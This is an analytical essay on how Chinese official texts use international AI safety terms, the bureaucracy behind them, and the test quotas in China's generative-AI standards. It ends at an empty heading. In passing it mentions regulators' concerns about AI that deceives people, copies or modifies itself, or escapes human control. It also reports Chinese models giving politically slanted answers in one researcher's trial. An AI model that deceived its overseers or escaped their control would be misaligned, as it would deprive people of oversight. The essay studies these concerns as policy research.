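# How Chinese official discourse uses international AI safety terms

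## Who speaks for China on AI, and how a phrase becomes official

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Its vocabulary developed mostly in English, in American and British universities, companies and government offices. The Chinese party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) now uses much of that vocabulary in speeches, plans, regulations and diplomatic texts. Some terms kept their original meaning, others took on a new one, and a few have a Chinese alternative. To judge what China has accepted, readers need to know who used a term, in what kind of document, and what the Chinese text says.

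Six terms recur. *Safety* came from engineering, and in the mid-2010s machine-learning researchers began to apply it to accidents in systems that learn. *Alignment*, making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, spread in the same years through the writing of computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. That worry goes back at least to Alan Turing in 1951, and the British government made the phrase common in diplomacy at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, became common only in 2023, when companies and policy researchers wanted a name for the systems they thought governments should watch first. *Human control* entered diplomacy through the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 had been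 calling for "meaningful human control" since 2013. *Incident* comes from aviation and computer security, where operators report failures so that others can learn from them.

### The speakers, in order of authority

The most authoritative statements come from Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, and the Politburo, its 24 most senior officials. These statements set a direction without giving details. In a 2018 speech, Xi said that China must "ensure AI is safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable"; the translator added the brackets because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, treats the sentence as a goal whose details ministries had to work out themselves, and found no sign up to that point that Xi had personally managed the AI regulations. No ministry will issue a decision that openly contradicts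 a statement at this level.

Texts that the leadership approves as a group carry more authority than a single speech. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a RAND study, lists party congress reports, five-year plans and the communiqués of the Central Committee (the larger body from which the Politburo is drawn) among these texts. Each is negotiated at length. Party leaders and research teams submit several thousand suggested revisions to a congress report over a year.

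The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the national AI development plan of 2017 and the "AI+" plan of 2025, which promotes AI use across the economy. Its plans commit ministries to work on a subject, but the results may come slowly. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year. By March 2025 the legislature's standing committee was promising only to "strengthen legislative research", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter that follows Chinese policy on AI risk.

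Two ministries address foreign audiences on AI. The Foreign Ministry's statements commit China to a position towards other governments but place no duty on Chinese developers. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI matters within the ministry. The Commerce Ministry deals with export controls, so its orders can bind companies that trade in AI technology. Its comments on AI are mostly about trade restrictions, with little on how a model should behave.

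The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and AI. It is both a state body and the office of a party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Its regulations are binding. Those on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (2023) require providers to register algorithms with the state and assess their security. Other ministries usually co-sign, and some write binding AI rules of their own, such as the regulation on ethics reviews, which reached its final trial form in April 2026. The draft, which the Georgetown research centre CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires companies and universities that build AI systems to set up or hire ethics committees.

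TC260, a committee under the CAC that writes technical standards, has less authority than the CAC itself. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is not binding. However, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that within four months TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the first version, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. A phrase in the Framework is therefore better evidence of where regulation may go than of what the state has already promised.

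Think tanks tied to ministries come next. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is under the industry ministry and has worked closely with the CAC on AI rules. Papers from these think tanks don't commit the state to anything, but the researchers who write them may later advise on a regulation or draft part of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which reconstructed how two AI regulations came about, found that the CAC can consult more than a hundred experts on a single text.

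State media are harder to rank because an article's authority depends on its byline. In the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, editorials rank first and "commentator" articles second, and Wang reports that both carry views the Central Committee has approved. Such an editorial outranks any think-tank paper and most ministry statements. Wang calls an article semi-authoritative when an official signs it with his own name in a party outlet, because it shows an influential person's view, which colleagues may dispute. An ordinary news story on AI does not commit anyone to a position.

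Scientists and companies speak for themselves, even when they use official language, and foreign readers can easily mistake an expert proposal for a government one. For example, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have published several versions of a model AI law, which is not an official draft. The third version, of March 2025, would protect whistleblowers. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed a set of non-binding AI safety commitments. Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its status is somewhere between that of an independent group and a government body. It claimed government backing, but Concordia AI noted at the time that no government representative had publicly confirmed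 this.

An agency's place in this ranking of voices does not always match its power, since an influential agency can publish little on AI risk. After the release of ChatGPT, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, reports that no public document announced this role and that CnAISDA sits under the commission.

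### Formulations, readouts and translations

The party conducts much of its business in fixed phrases, called *tifa* in Chinese and usually translated as "official formulations". China Media Project's *Watchwords the life of the party* (2012) describes them as political signals that leaders choose deliberately, and calls the report to each five-yearly party congress the party's "general lexicon". According to Wang, a true formulation can be clearly traced to the authority of party leaders, appears in party documents and recurs word for word, because the party regards a different wording as a different policy. A slogan does not qualify just because it is popular. Many formulations also combine two competing aims, both of which officials must pursue.

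In Wang's account, officials and researchers first argue over wording in internal documents that the public does not see. Once the leadership has settled on a phrase, party media publish and explain it. Lower officials then repeat it in their own speeches and articles, a practice called *biaotai*, or declaring one's position. Because repeating the phrase shows loyalty, not repeating it can be a form of resistance.

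The phrase "integrated approach to development and security" went through this whole process. Since 2002 the party's formula had made development its top priority. In 2014 Xi began trying out phrases that put security on an equal footing, but the party's collective documents did not adopt the change for six years. In 2020 the Central Committee endorsed a final wording. Wang counted 40 uses of the phrase in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. The case also shows that the method is of little use in real time. An analyst in 2014 could not have known that Xi was meeting resistance, because the gap between his wording and the party's became visible only when the party adopted the change.

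A better way to read an official document than counting its words is to compare it with the last authoritative text on the same subject, note what has been added, dropped or reordered, and then check whether other officials repeat the changes. The 20th Party Congress report of 2022 uses *anquan* 91 times, up from 54 in the previous report, and many foreign commentators drew conclusions from the increase. Wang rejects that inference, and a party newspaper had already criticised this kind of word counting in 2012.

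Much of the evidence on AI comes from *readouts*, governments' own published accounts of meetings. A readout is selective, and the other side's version may differ. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) compares the session's readout with earlier texts and identifies two phrases that the Chinese government had not used about AI before, "unprecedented risks and challenges" and "global public good". It also points to a call for "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", which was more specific than the Central Committee's promise of July 2024 to set up oversight systems for AI safety. But the readout did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence. The comparison suggests that concern among top leaders had grown and become a little more concrete.

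The readout also included the old formula, "safe, reliable and controllable". Ten days earlier the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had used it in an essay for the party's theoretical journal. Concordia AI took this as a hint that he worried about losing control of AI, which seems to read too much into it. A minister who repeats a seven-year-old phrase of Xi's is following party discipline, so the repetition is very little evidence of his own fears. A new phrase, or the absence of the old one, would have been stronger evidence.

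Mokry (2022) compared Chinese foreign-policy statements with their official English versions and found that many pairs differ significantly because they address different audiences. A reader who has only the English may be studying what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. Both versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out with an official English text. Sheehan and Singer count this as a sign of foreign ambitions, but they conclude that the revised Framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and developers, partly because the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later. Where the Chinese and English differ, the Chinese is the better guide to what officials in China have to carry out.

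### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The term "deepfake" shows how a phrase moves from experts into law. It comes from the username of someone who posted face-swapped pornography on Reddit in late 2017. Chinese state media first used a direct translation, *shendu weizao* ("deep forgery"), in August 2018, and nearly all their early articles on the subject cited American research. In February 2019, a face-swapped clip from a Hong Kong television drama went viral in China, and regulators took an interest. In December 2020, the Central Committee called for rules on deepfakes, using the term *shendu weizao*.

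By then the in-house think tank of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had proposed a rival term, "deep synthesis" (*shendu hecheng*). Its May 2020 report on AI-generated media called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" label for the whole technology. Tencent's film, game and streaming businesses could use such tools, and the company had good reason to fear a ban. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the new term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. The final text, which followed in November, does not use the word "deepfake".

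Nobody outside the process knows how the phrase "deep synthesis" got into the regulation. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or the drafters may have picked it up from policy debate. It is a regulator's term and lacks the standing of a formulation from Xi, but choosing it still changed what the state controlled. The term sounds milder than "deepfake" but covers AI-generated text and image enhancement as well as swapped faces, so the regulation reached further than one on deepfakes would have.

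### Norms, and three ways to treat a foreign term

A *norm* is a shared standard of proper conduct that states invoke against one another, whether or not it is law. For instance, governments condemn nuclear tests even though the treaty that bans them everywhere has never entered into force. Using the same term as another government is far from sharing a norm with it, but once a state has put a term into its own documents, other states can hold it to what it wrote.

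*Adoption* means taking over a term unchanged, as the Central Committee did with "deepfake" in 2020. *Adaptation* means taking over a term but changing its meaning. The revised AI Safety Governance Framework, for example, uses "loss of control" both for AI systems that escape human command and for the uncontrolled spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *Contestation* means disputing a term or offering a rival, as Tencent did with "deep synthesis", which the CAC later made official. A term can be treated in more than one of these ways within a few years, so any classification should specify the date and the speaker.

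### The limits of public texts

Nearly all the evidence on this subject consists of documents that the Chinese state chose to publish. They leave out the internal arguments that produced the wording, and they tend to present policy as continuous even when it has changed. Sheehan, who has interviewed advisers to the drafters, still describes parts of his account of rivalries between agencies as informed speculation.

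Even the published record is incomplete. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, which covers translations up to December 2025, reports that China's standards body often delays releasing the full text of new AI safety standards for months. It also says it is unclear how closely companies in a hurry to release new models will follow them. A term in a standard is therefore evidence of what regulators want from developers. Finding out whether a laboratory has changed how it trains or tests a model requires other evidence, such as independent tests, company disclosures and enforcement records.

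## One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean *safety*, *security* or both. In English, *safety* usually means freedom from accidents and unintended harm, while *security* means protection from people who want to do harm. Chinese writers rely on context to show which meaning they intend. Translators into English have to choose a word each time, and their choice affects whether foreign readers take a text on AI to be about engineering or about policing and defence.

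### Three phrases in two languages

In May 2025 the State Council Information Office published China's first white paper devoted to national security. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, the white paper came with only a short English abstract. A full bilingual version, *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), followed. The table shows two phrases from that version alongside the title of a Chinese AI standard.

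| Chinese | Word for word | English versions |
|---|---|---|
| 以人民安全为宗旨、以政治安全为根本 | takes the people's *anquan* as its purpose and political *anquan* as its root | "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security" |
| 加强重点行业、重点领域安全监管 | strengthen *anquan* supervision in key industries and key fields | "strengthened security supervision in key industries and sectors" |
| 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 | basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services | "Basic security requirements" (the drafters); "Basic safety requirements" (CSET) |

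The Chinese text of the white paper uses the same word for the security of the people and of the political order. The full English version uses "safety" for the people and "security" for the political order, which makes them look like different goods. The difference doesn't reflect a distinction in policy, because the earlier abstract, copied on a Chinese military university's website, has "the people's security" at the same point (NUDT's *Abstract of white paper on China's national security in new era* (2026)). It also obscures an argument in the white paper, which describes the party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole" and so implies that whatever protects party rule also protects the public.

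The phrase "security supervision" comes from a passage on workplace accidents, which fell by 11 percent in 2024 to 21,800. An English speaker would expect "safety inspections" there, because "security supervision" suggests guards and police, whom the Chinese sentence does not mention.

In February 2024, TC260 released a technical document with the drafters' own English title on the cover of the Chinese original, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). CSET published an English translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). CSET explains in a note that it chose "safety" because the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. That description fits the clauses on inaccurate answers well, but it fits poorly with those on subversion and separatism,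 which the Chinese state regards as the work of enemies. Using "security" instead obscures how much of the document is about privacy, copyright and discrimination.

Even careful translators don't always use the same English word. A national standard replaced the technical document in 2025, and CSET also translated the standard, as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). One of its rules requires companies to separate the computers that train a model from those that serve users. CSET's translation uses the heading "Model Environment Security" for the rule and "Model Environment Safety" for the test of it. Stanford's DigiChina project preferred "security" when it translated a leading think tank's paper on AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) uses the word even to introduce Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics,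 fictional rules to stop robots from hurting people.

### The party's idea of national security

Xi Jinping proposed the "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first full meeting of the party's new national security commission. The white paper lists twenty domains under it, including politics, territory, the military, food, the deep sea, data and artificial intelligence. The list is open-ended and is meant to change as the country develops.

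Political security ranks first among the domains. The drafters call it the "lifeline" of national security and define its core as the security of the regime and the political system, above all the Communist Party's hold on government. Officials must plan security in every other domain with political security in mind, and stop non-political risks from growing into political ones. Political security also covers ideology. The drafters include upholding Marxism and keeping the internet "healthy and clean" among the measures that protect the party's position.

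Under the doctrine, a technical fault in an AI system can become a matter of state security even if no enemy was involved. If a chatbot wrongly told thousands of people that their bank was about to fail, a Western engineer would call this a reliability problem. A Chinese official who follows the doctrine would also have to ask whether the depositors might protest outside a government office.

In the doctrine, technology is both a source of danger and something China needs to hold securely. The Chinese text of the white paper says that foreigners still control some "key core technologies" and that the economic recovery is not yet firm. The official English omits both points and begins the sentence with natural disasters. Mokry found the same kind of difference in foreign-policy statements. Here it removes one sense of *anquan*, secure supply. TC260 had that sense in mind in 2024 when it told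 AI providers to assess whether their supply of chips, software and computing power was stable.

The doctrine is also broad enough to include dangers that have little to do with party rule. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a journal managed by the *People's Daily* that existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival) belong on the national security agenda. Concordia AI, which reported the essay, saw it as a possible basis for cooperation with the United States. The same month, the government released a new national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

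### What a chatbot has to pass

The doctrine does not specify what a company should test. The generative AI regulation, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also register the model with the regulator and pass a security assessment before release. TC260's February 2024 document set out what to assess, and companies had to submit the results when they registered.

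The national standard that replaced it, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. Two companion standards cover data labelling and training data. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing, which gives providers a strong reason to comply. The drafters included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard covers only services to the public, so it does not apply to models that a laboratory keeps in-house.

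Both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard have the same list of 31 risks, in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values", the party's official list of national, social and personal virtues (8 risks)
- discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health (9)
- commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health (7)
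- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2)

Between three and eight of the 31 risks, or about a tenth to a quarter, are political, depending on how broadly one defines the term. Three of the eight risks under core values are plainly political: inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the country's image; and inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. The other five are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, "false and harmful information", and anything else that the law prohibits. Many governments restrict some content of these kinds, though "false and harmful information" is vague enough for political use.

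The tests give those items more weight than their number suggests. A provider must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Each risk under core values needs at least 200 keywords and each kind of discrimination at least 100, while the other three groups have no quota. The provider must also write test questions that could lead the model into a risky answer, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the rest. The 2025 standard prescribes these checks, with almost the same numbers as in 2024:

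| What the provider checks | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | none | at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | none | at least 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | at least 2,000 questions | at least 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
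| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 questions | at least 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | at least 500 questions | at least 300 | refuses at most 5% |

A provider must also sample each data source before using it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks.

The pass mark for answers is fairly lenient, since a model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. An ethnic slur, a privacy breach and a call for revolution each count as one failure. In 2024, TC260 also let companies run the assessment in-house, provided that people in charge of the company, its security and its legal affairs signed the report.

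The standard requires a set of questions that a model should *not* refuse. They have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, with at least 20 questions on each. A chatbot would therefore fail if its developer trained it to refuse anything about Chinese politics to be safe. It has to give acceptable answers, which is a stronger requirement than a ban on certain statements. Alibaba described one way to meet it in a report of April 2025. As Concordia AI summarises it, the company keeps a library of pre-approved answers to common questions and screens the model's other replies for content that breaks the rules.

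The 31 risks do not include weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes human control. In February 2024, TC260 did tell providers to watch for long-term risks and to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. In the same sentence, it warned of AI that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. But TC260 attached no test to that sentence, which is missing from the draft national standard of May 2024 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2024) and from the final version. The published texts contain no explanation for the omission. The drafters may have thought that a warning without a test did not belong in a standard.

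### Safety or information control?

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argued in 2025 that foreigners who see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety converging have misread the word *anquan*. He was answering Sheehan and Singer, among others, as well as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Singer had cited the safety commitments of seventeen Chinese companies as evidence of a consensus. Colville replied that ten of them had also contributed to the standards described above. In his view, those standards, which put the security of the regime first, are the better guide to what the companies meant by *anquan*.

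His best evidence is a set of sample test questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped write and that was sold as a supplement to the standard. The set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as a case of "undermining national unity". In the set, academic research and public art can also count as terrorism or extremism. The supplement is not part of the standard, and companies write their own question banks, so it shows how one influential drafter read the rules but not what every company tests.

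Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, but steered him towards government-sponsored ones. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any had taken place. This was a small trial of a handful of questions, and he doesn't report repeating them. But he reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so its answer probably came from the model's training and not from a filter in the company's own app. Users abroad who run such a model themselves may therefore get the same answers.

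Sheehan and Singer argue, by contrast, that Chinese documents address both content control and fear of catastrophe. They cite the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose revised version covers nearly thirty risks, including political content, weapons knowledge and loss of human control. They do not deny that political content has driven China's binding rules, and they expect it to remain the higher priority. But they see no contradiction between the two concerns, because an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

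The two sides are mostly talking about different documents. The Framework is guidance and covers both concerns. The standard that supports filing covers content control and a good deal of ordinary consumer protection, but nothing specific on catastrophe. Colville therefore has the stronger argument about binding practice up to the 2025 standards, although "information control" poorly describes the 23 risks outside the core-values group. Alibaba's safety report fits his account, since Concordia AI found that the report dealt mostly with compliance and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

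Zhang and colleagues also find that current Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems. They are more hopeful about future rules, because a regulator that already sets numerical pass marks could add tests for catastrophic risks. They see the existing pass marks as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on a model's capabilities. That seems generous, because the pass marks are based on how often a model's answers contain forbidden content, which is weak evidence of what the model could help someone do.

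### A chatbot that criticises the Party

Suppose a user in Shanghai asks a chatbot whether China would be better governed if several parties competed for power, and the chatbot says yes and gives its reasons.

No item in the Chinese standard forbids criticism of the Party as such, but an assessor could easily classify the answer as subversion, harm to the country's image or damage to social stability. CSET's summary of the 2024 draft lists criticism of the Party's monopoly on power among the content that the standard is meant to prevent. The answer is therefore unsafe and counts against the 90 percent pass mark. The chatbot can't always avoid this by refusing, because it has to answer most questions about China's political system.

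Foreign safety institutes would not regard the answer as a safety failure. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks. That might cover a covert campaign to change people's political views, whichever side it took, but not one frank reply to a direct question.

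Some Western writers would reverse the Chinese verdict. Colville cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks. By that reasoning, a chatbot that has learned to defend the Party is a safety concern.

### A model that answers a question about pathogens

Whether a model should answer depends on the question. If a student asks how influenza spreads, both sides want the model to answer. The Chinese standard requires it to, because a model may refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content.

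Suppose the user asks how to make a virus spread more easily between people, and the model gives correct laboratory instructions. This is a central case for foreign institutes. The British institute tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons. Attacks with such weapons are one of the four risks in the European code, and Zhang and colleagues note that a Californian law in force since January 2026 names assistance with them as a dangerous capability. Developers under these rules must find out whether a model could give such help and decide in advance what to do if it can.

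Under the 2025 standard the result is less clear. An assessor could call the answer a danger to national security or to other people's health, or apply the clause on content that the law prohibits. But the instructions are accurate, don't promote terrorism, and contain no political message. More importantly, the standard doesn't require anyone to ask the question. A developer can write 2,000 test questions that meet every quota without including any about pathogens, and its model can pass every test and still be able to give the instructions.

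A Chinese official would almost certainly call that model dangerous. The Framework recommends keeping sensitive data on biological weapons out of training, and the word *anquan* covers a man-made epidemic. But the prescribed tests check how a model answers questions about the Party, so a developer who ran only those tests might never find out how its model answers questions about viruses.

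## Controllable, loss of control, under human control

The Chinese word *kekong* (可控, "controllable") does not specify who controls what. In texts on AI, it can mean that China makes its own chips, that a regulator can check what companies do, or that an engineer can switch off a model. Its opposite, *shikong* (失控, "loss of control"), is nearly as broad. AI researchers who write in English use "loss of control" mostly for systems that people can no longer direct or stop, so they can easily mistake a Chinese sentence about supply chains or censorship for one about such systems.

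### Four senses of control

Chinese official texts on AI use the idea of control in four senses, each with its own typical phrase.

| Sense | Official phrase | English | Who should control what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliant supply | 自主可控 | "self-reliant and controllable" | China, its chips and basic software |
| State supervision | 生成内容的可控性、合规性和安全性 | "the controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content" | Regulators, and companies on their behalf, what AI services produce |
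| Containment | 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons | Governments, the knowledge needed to make weapons |
| Human command | 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" | People, the AI system itself |

The phrase for self-reliant supply comes from the readout of the Politburo's AI session in April 2025. The other three are in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a paper from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, quotes them in Chinese and English.

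A system can be under control in one sense and out of control in another. Suppose a Chinese company runs a chatbot that follows instructions on American chips. Its engineers can stop the chatbot whenever they like, but the US government can cut off the supply of chips, so the system isn't *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). Switching to Chinese chips would solve that problem but wouldn't make the chatbot any easier to stop. If a user asks for an essay in favour of multi-party elections and the chatbot writes it, the chatbot is under the user's control, but a regulator would say that the company has failed to control its content.

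The two meanings of *shikong* are the most likely to confuse foreign readers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run it. If a terrorist asks such a model how to make a nerve agent and it answers correctly, the model has done what its user wanted, and English-speaking researchers call this misuse. In the Framework it is a loss of control, because the authorities that guard dangerous knowledge have lost control of it.

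### From a plan for industry to a phrase of Xi's

The formula "safe, reliable and controllable" slightly predates Xi's use of it in his 2018 speech. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 called for the "safe, reliable and controllable development" of AI. The plan also set targets for the size of the industry, and the three adjectives describe how a whole technology should grow. "Controllable" there mainly means supervised by the state.

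In June 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for AI governance, one of them titled "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Under this principle, developers should make their systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually make it possible to audit, supervise and trace them. "Controllable" has become a property of the individual system, which brings the term closer to meaning human command. But audits and traceability mostly help outside inspectors, so state supervision is still part of the meaning.

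The same committee was much clearer in September 2021, when it issued ethical norms for AI. Under the heading "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信), the norms give people the right to refuse an AI service, to end an interaction, and to stop an AI system at any time. The passage ends with an instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Here, "controllable" clearly means under human command. However, a committee of experts wrote the norms, and they had no legal force.

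Xi gave the idea much more authority in October 2023 with his Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals addressed to other governments. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risk, quotes the initiative's call to improve the "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" of AI technology, which adds fairness to the old formula. The initiative also repeated the 2021 sentence about human control and addressed it to developers. From then on, the leadership had both a general phrase that could cover almost any kind of control and a specific one about human command.

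At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of China's seven top leaders, compared AI to a car on a highway, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. According to Concordia AI's account of the speech, Ding was talking about competition between states. He called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, and wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, as it had with nuclear and biological risks. The brakes therefore stand for rules that governments set, and "under control" means supervision by states, including states acting together, although the image alone could also describe human command of a machine.

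Ding's use of "gray rhino" was significant because Chinese officials seldom apply the term to a specific risk. Concordia AI notes that in finance the label has tended to accompany concrete government action. That is a reason to take the speech seriously, but the parallel is loose because Chinese regulators have direct power over Chinese banks and none over American AI companies, whose competition was part of what worried Ding. He was also criticising a race in which US export controls put China at a disadvantage.

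On 28 February the Politburo discussed public safety, and Xi listed AI among the risks that the state should prevent in advance. The others included natural disasters, workplace accidents, and unsafe food and medicine. He was again describing state supervision, like food inspection.

Xi Jinping used "controllable" in two senses at the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, according to the readout. He first called for China to master advanced chips and basic software and build a "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) foundation for AI, which is about dependence on other countries. He later called for laws, ethical guidelines, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Here the word refers to supervision and perhaps also to human command, since an emergency response system would be useful against a model that had escaped its operators, though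 the readout did not mention such a case.

The choice of lecturer is weak evidence on this point. Concordia AI notes that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo that day, is a computer vision specialist who had rarely spoken publicly about large models. Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, but nothing in the readout shows this.

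The specific phrase reappeared in the Framework in September 2025. Xi used it at the White House on 24 September 2026, when he said that China and the United States should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the line almost exactly, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

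The wording was therefore five years old when Xi used it in Washington. It began with an expert committee, but now the general secretary was using it in person and his foreign minister was repeating it, which is how a formulation becomes established. The phrase refers to human command, though sources differ on what humans should control. The 2021 norms and the Framework say that *AI* should stay under human control, while in the English reports of Xi's and Wang's remarks it is the *development* of AI. If the Chinese wording makes the same distinction, it leaves room for the older sense, since the humans who control the development of a technology include the officials who regulate it.

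### How the Framework is built

TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the work on the second version with guidance from the CAC. CNCERT brought in AI institutes, research organisations and companies, according to the CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer found that the document acknowledges Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors.

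The CAC calls the result a "technical document". AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the first version as applying mainly to the private sector and not to government. That version's advice on control is therefore mostly for companies, about their products.

Both versions begin with principles and go on to types of risk, technical countermeasures, broader governance measures and safety guidelines. The core of each version matches every risk with countermeasures that a developer or operator can take. The governance measures are for the authorities and the industry as a whole, and include laws, ethics reviews, shared risk databases and a system for assessing AI safety.

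Version 1.0 had four principles: be cautious but tolerant of innovation, respond quickly to risks, combine technology with management, and cooperate openly. Version 2.0 added a fifth, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, cites Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the change a "major leap" and thought the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang wrote this in a commentary for the CAC's own website, so it is partly promotion, but it shows which change the regulator was happy to see emphasised.

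Version 2.0 divides risks into three groups. *Inherent* risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model whose decisions nobody can explain. *Application* risks come from how it is used, such as criminals producing deepfakes. *Derivative* risks are the wider effects on society, including lost jobs, heavy use of electricity and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

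Accounts differ on whether the first version had the third group. Geopolitechs lists it for both versions, but SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards office in China, says it was new in 2.0, and Jiang agrees. The difference is smaller than it looks, because version 1.0 already included worries about employment and AI escaping control but placed them among the risks of application.

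The safety guidelines changed more. In version 1.0, TC260 organised them by audience, such as developers, service providers and users. Version 2.0 contains more than thirty measures, arranged by stage from research through deployment and operation to use. Developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model if a new one causes problems. Companies should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keep logs during operation. These are ordinary engineering practices, but they matter for human control. An operator without logs may not notice that a system has gone wrong, and one who cannot restore an earlier version may have to shut down the service to repair it.

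### Open weights and weapons knowledge

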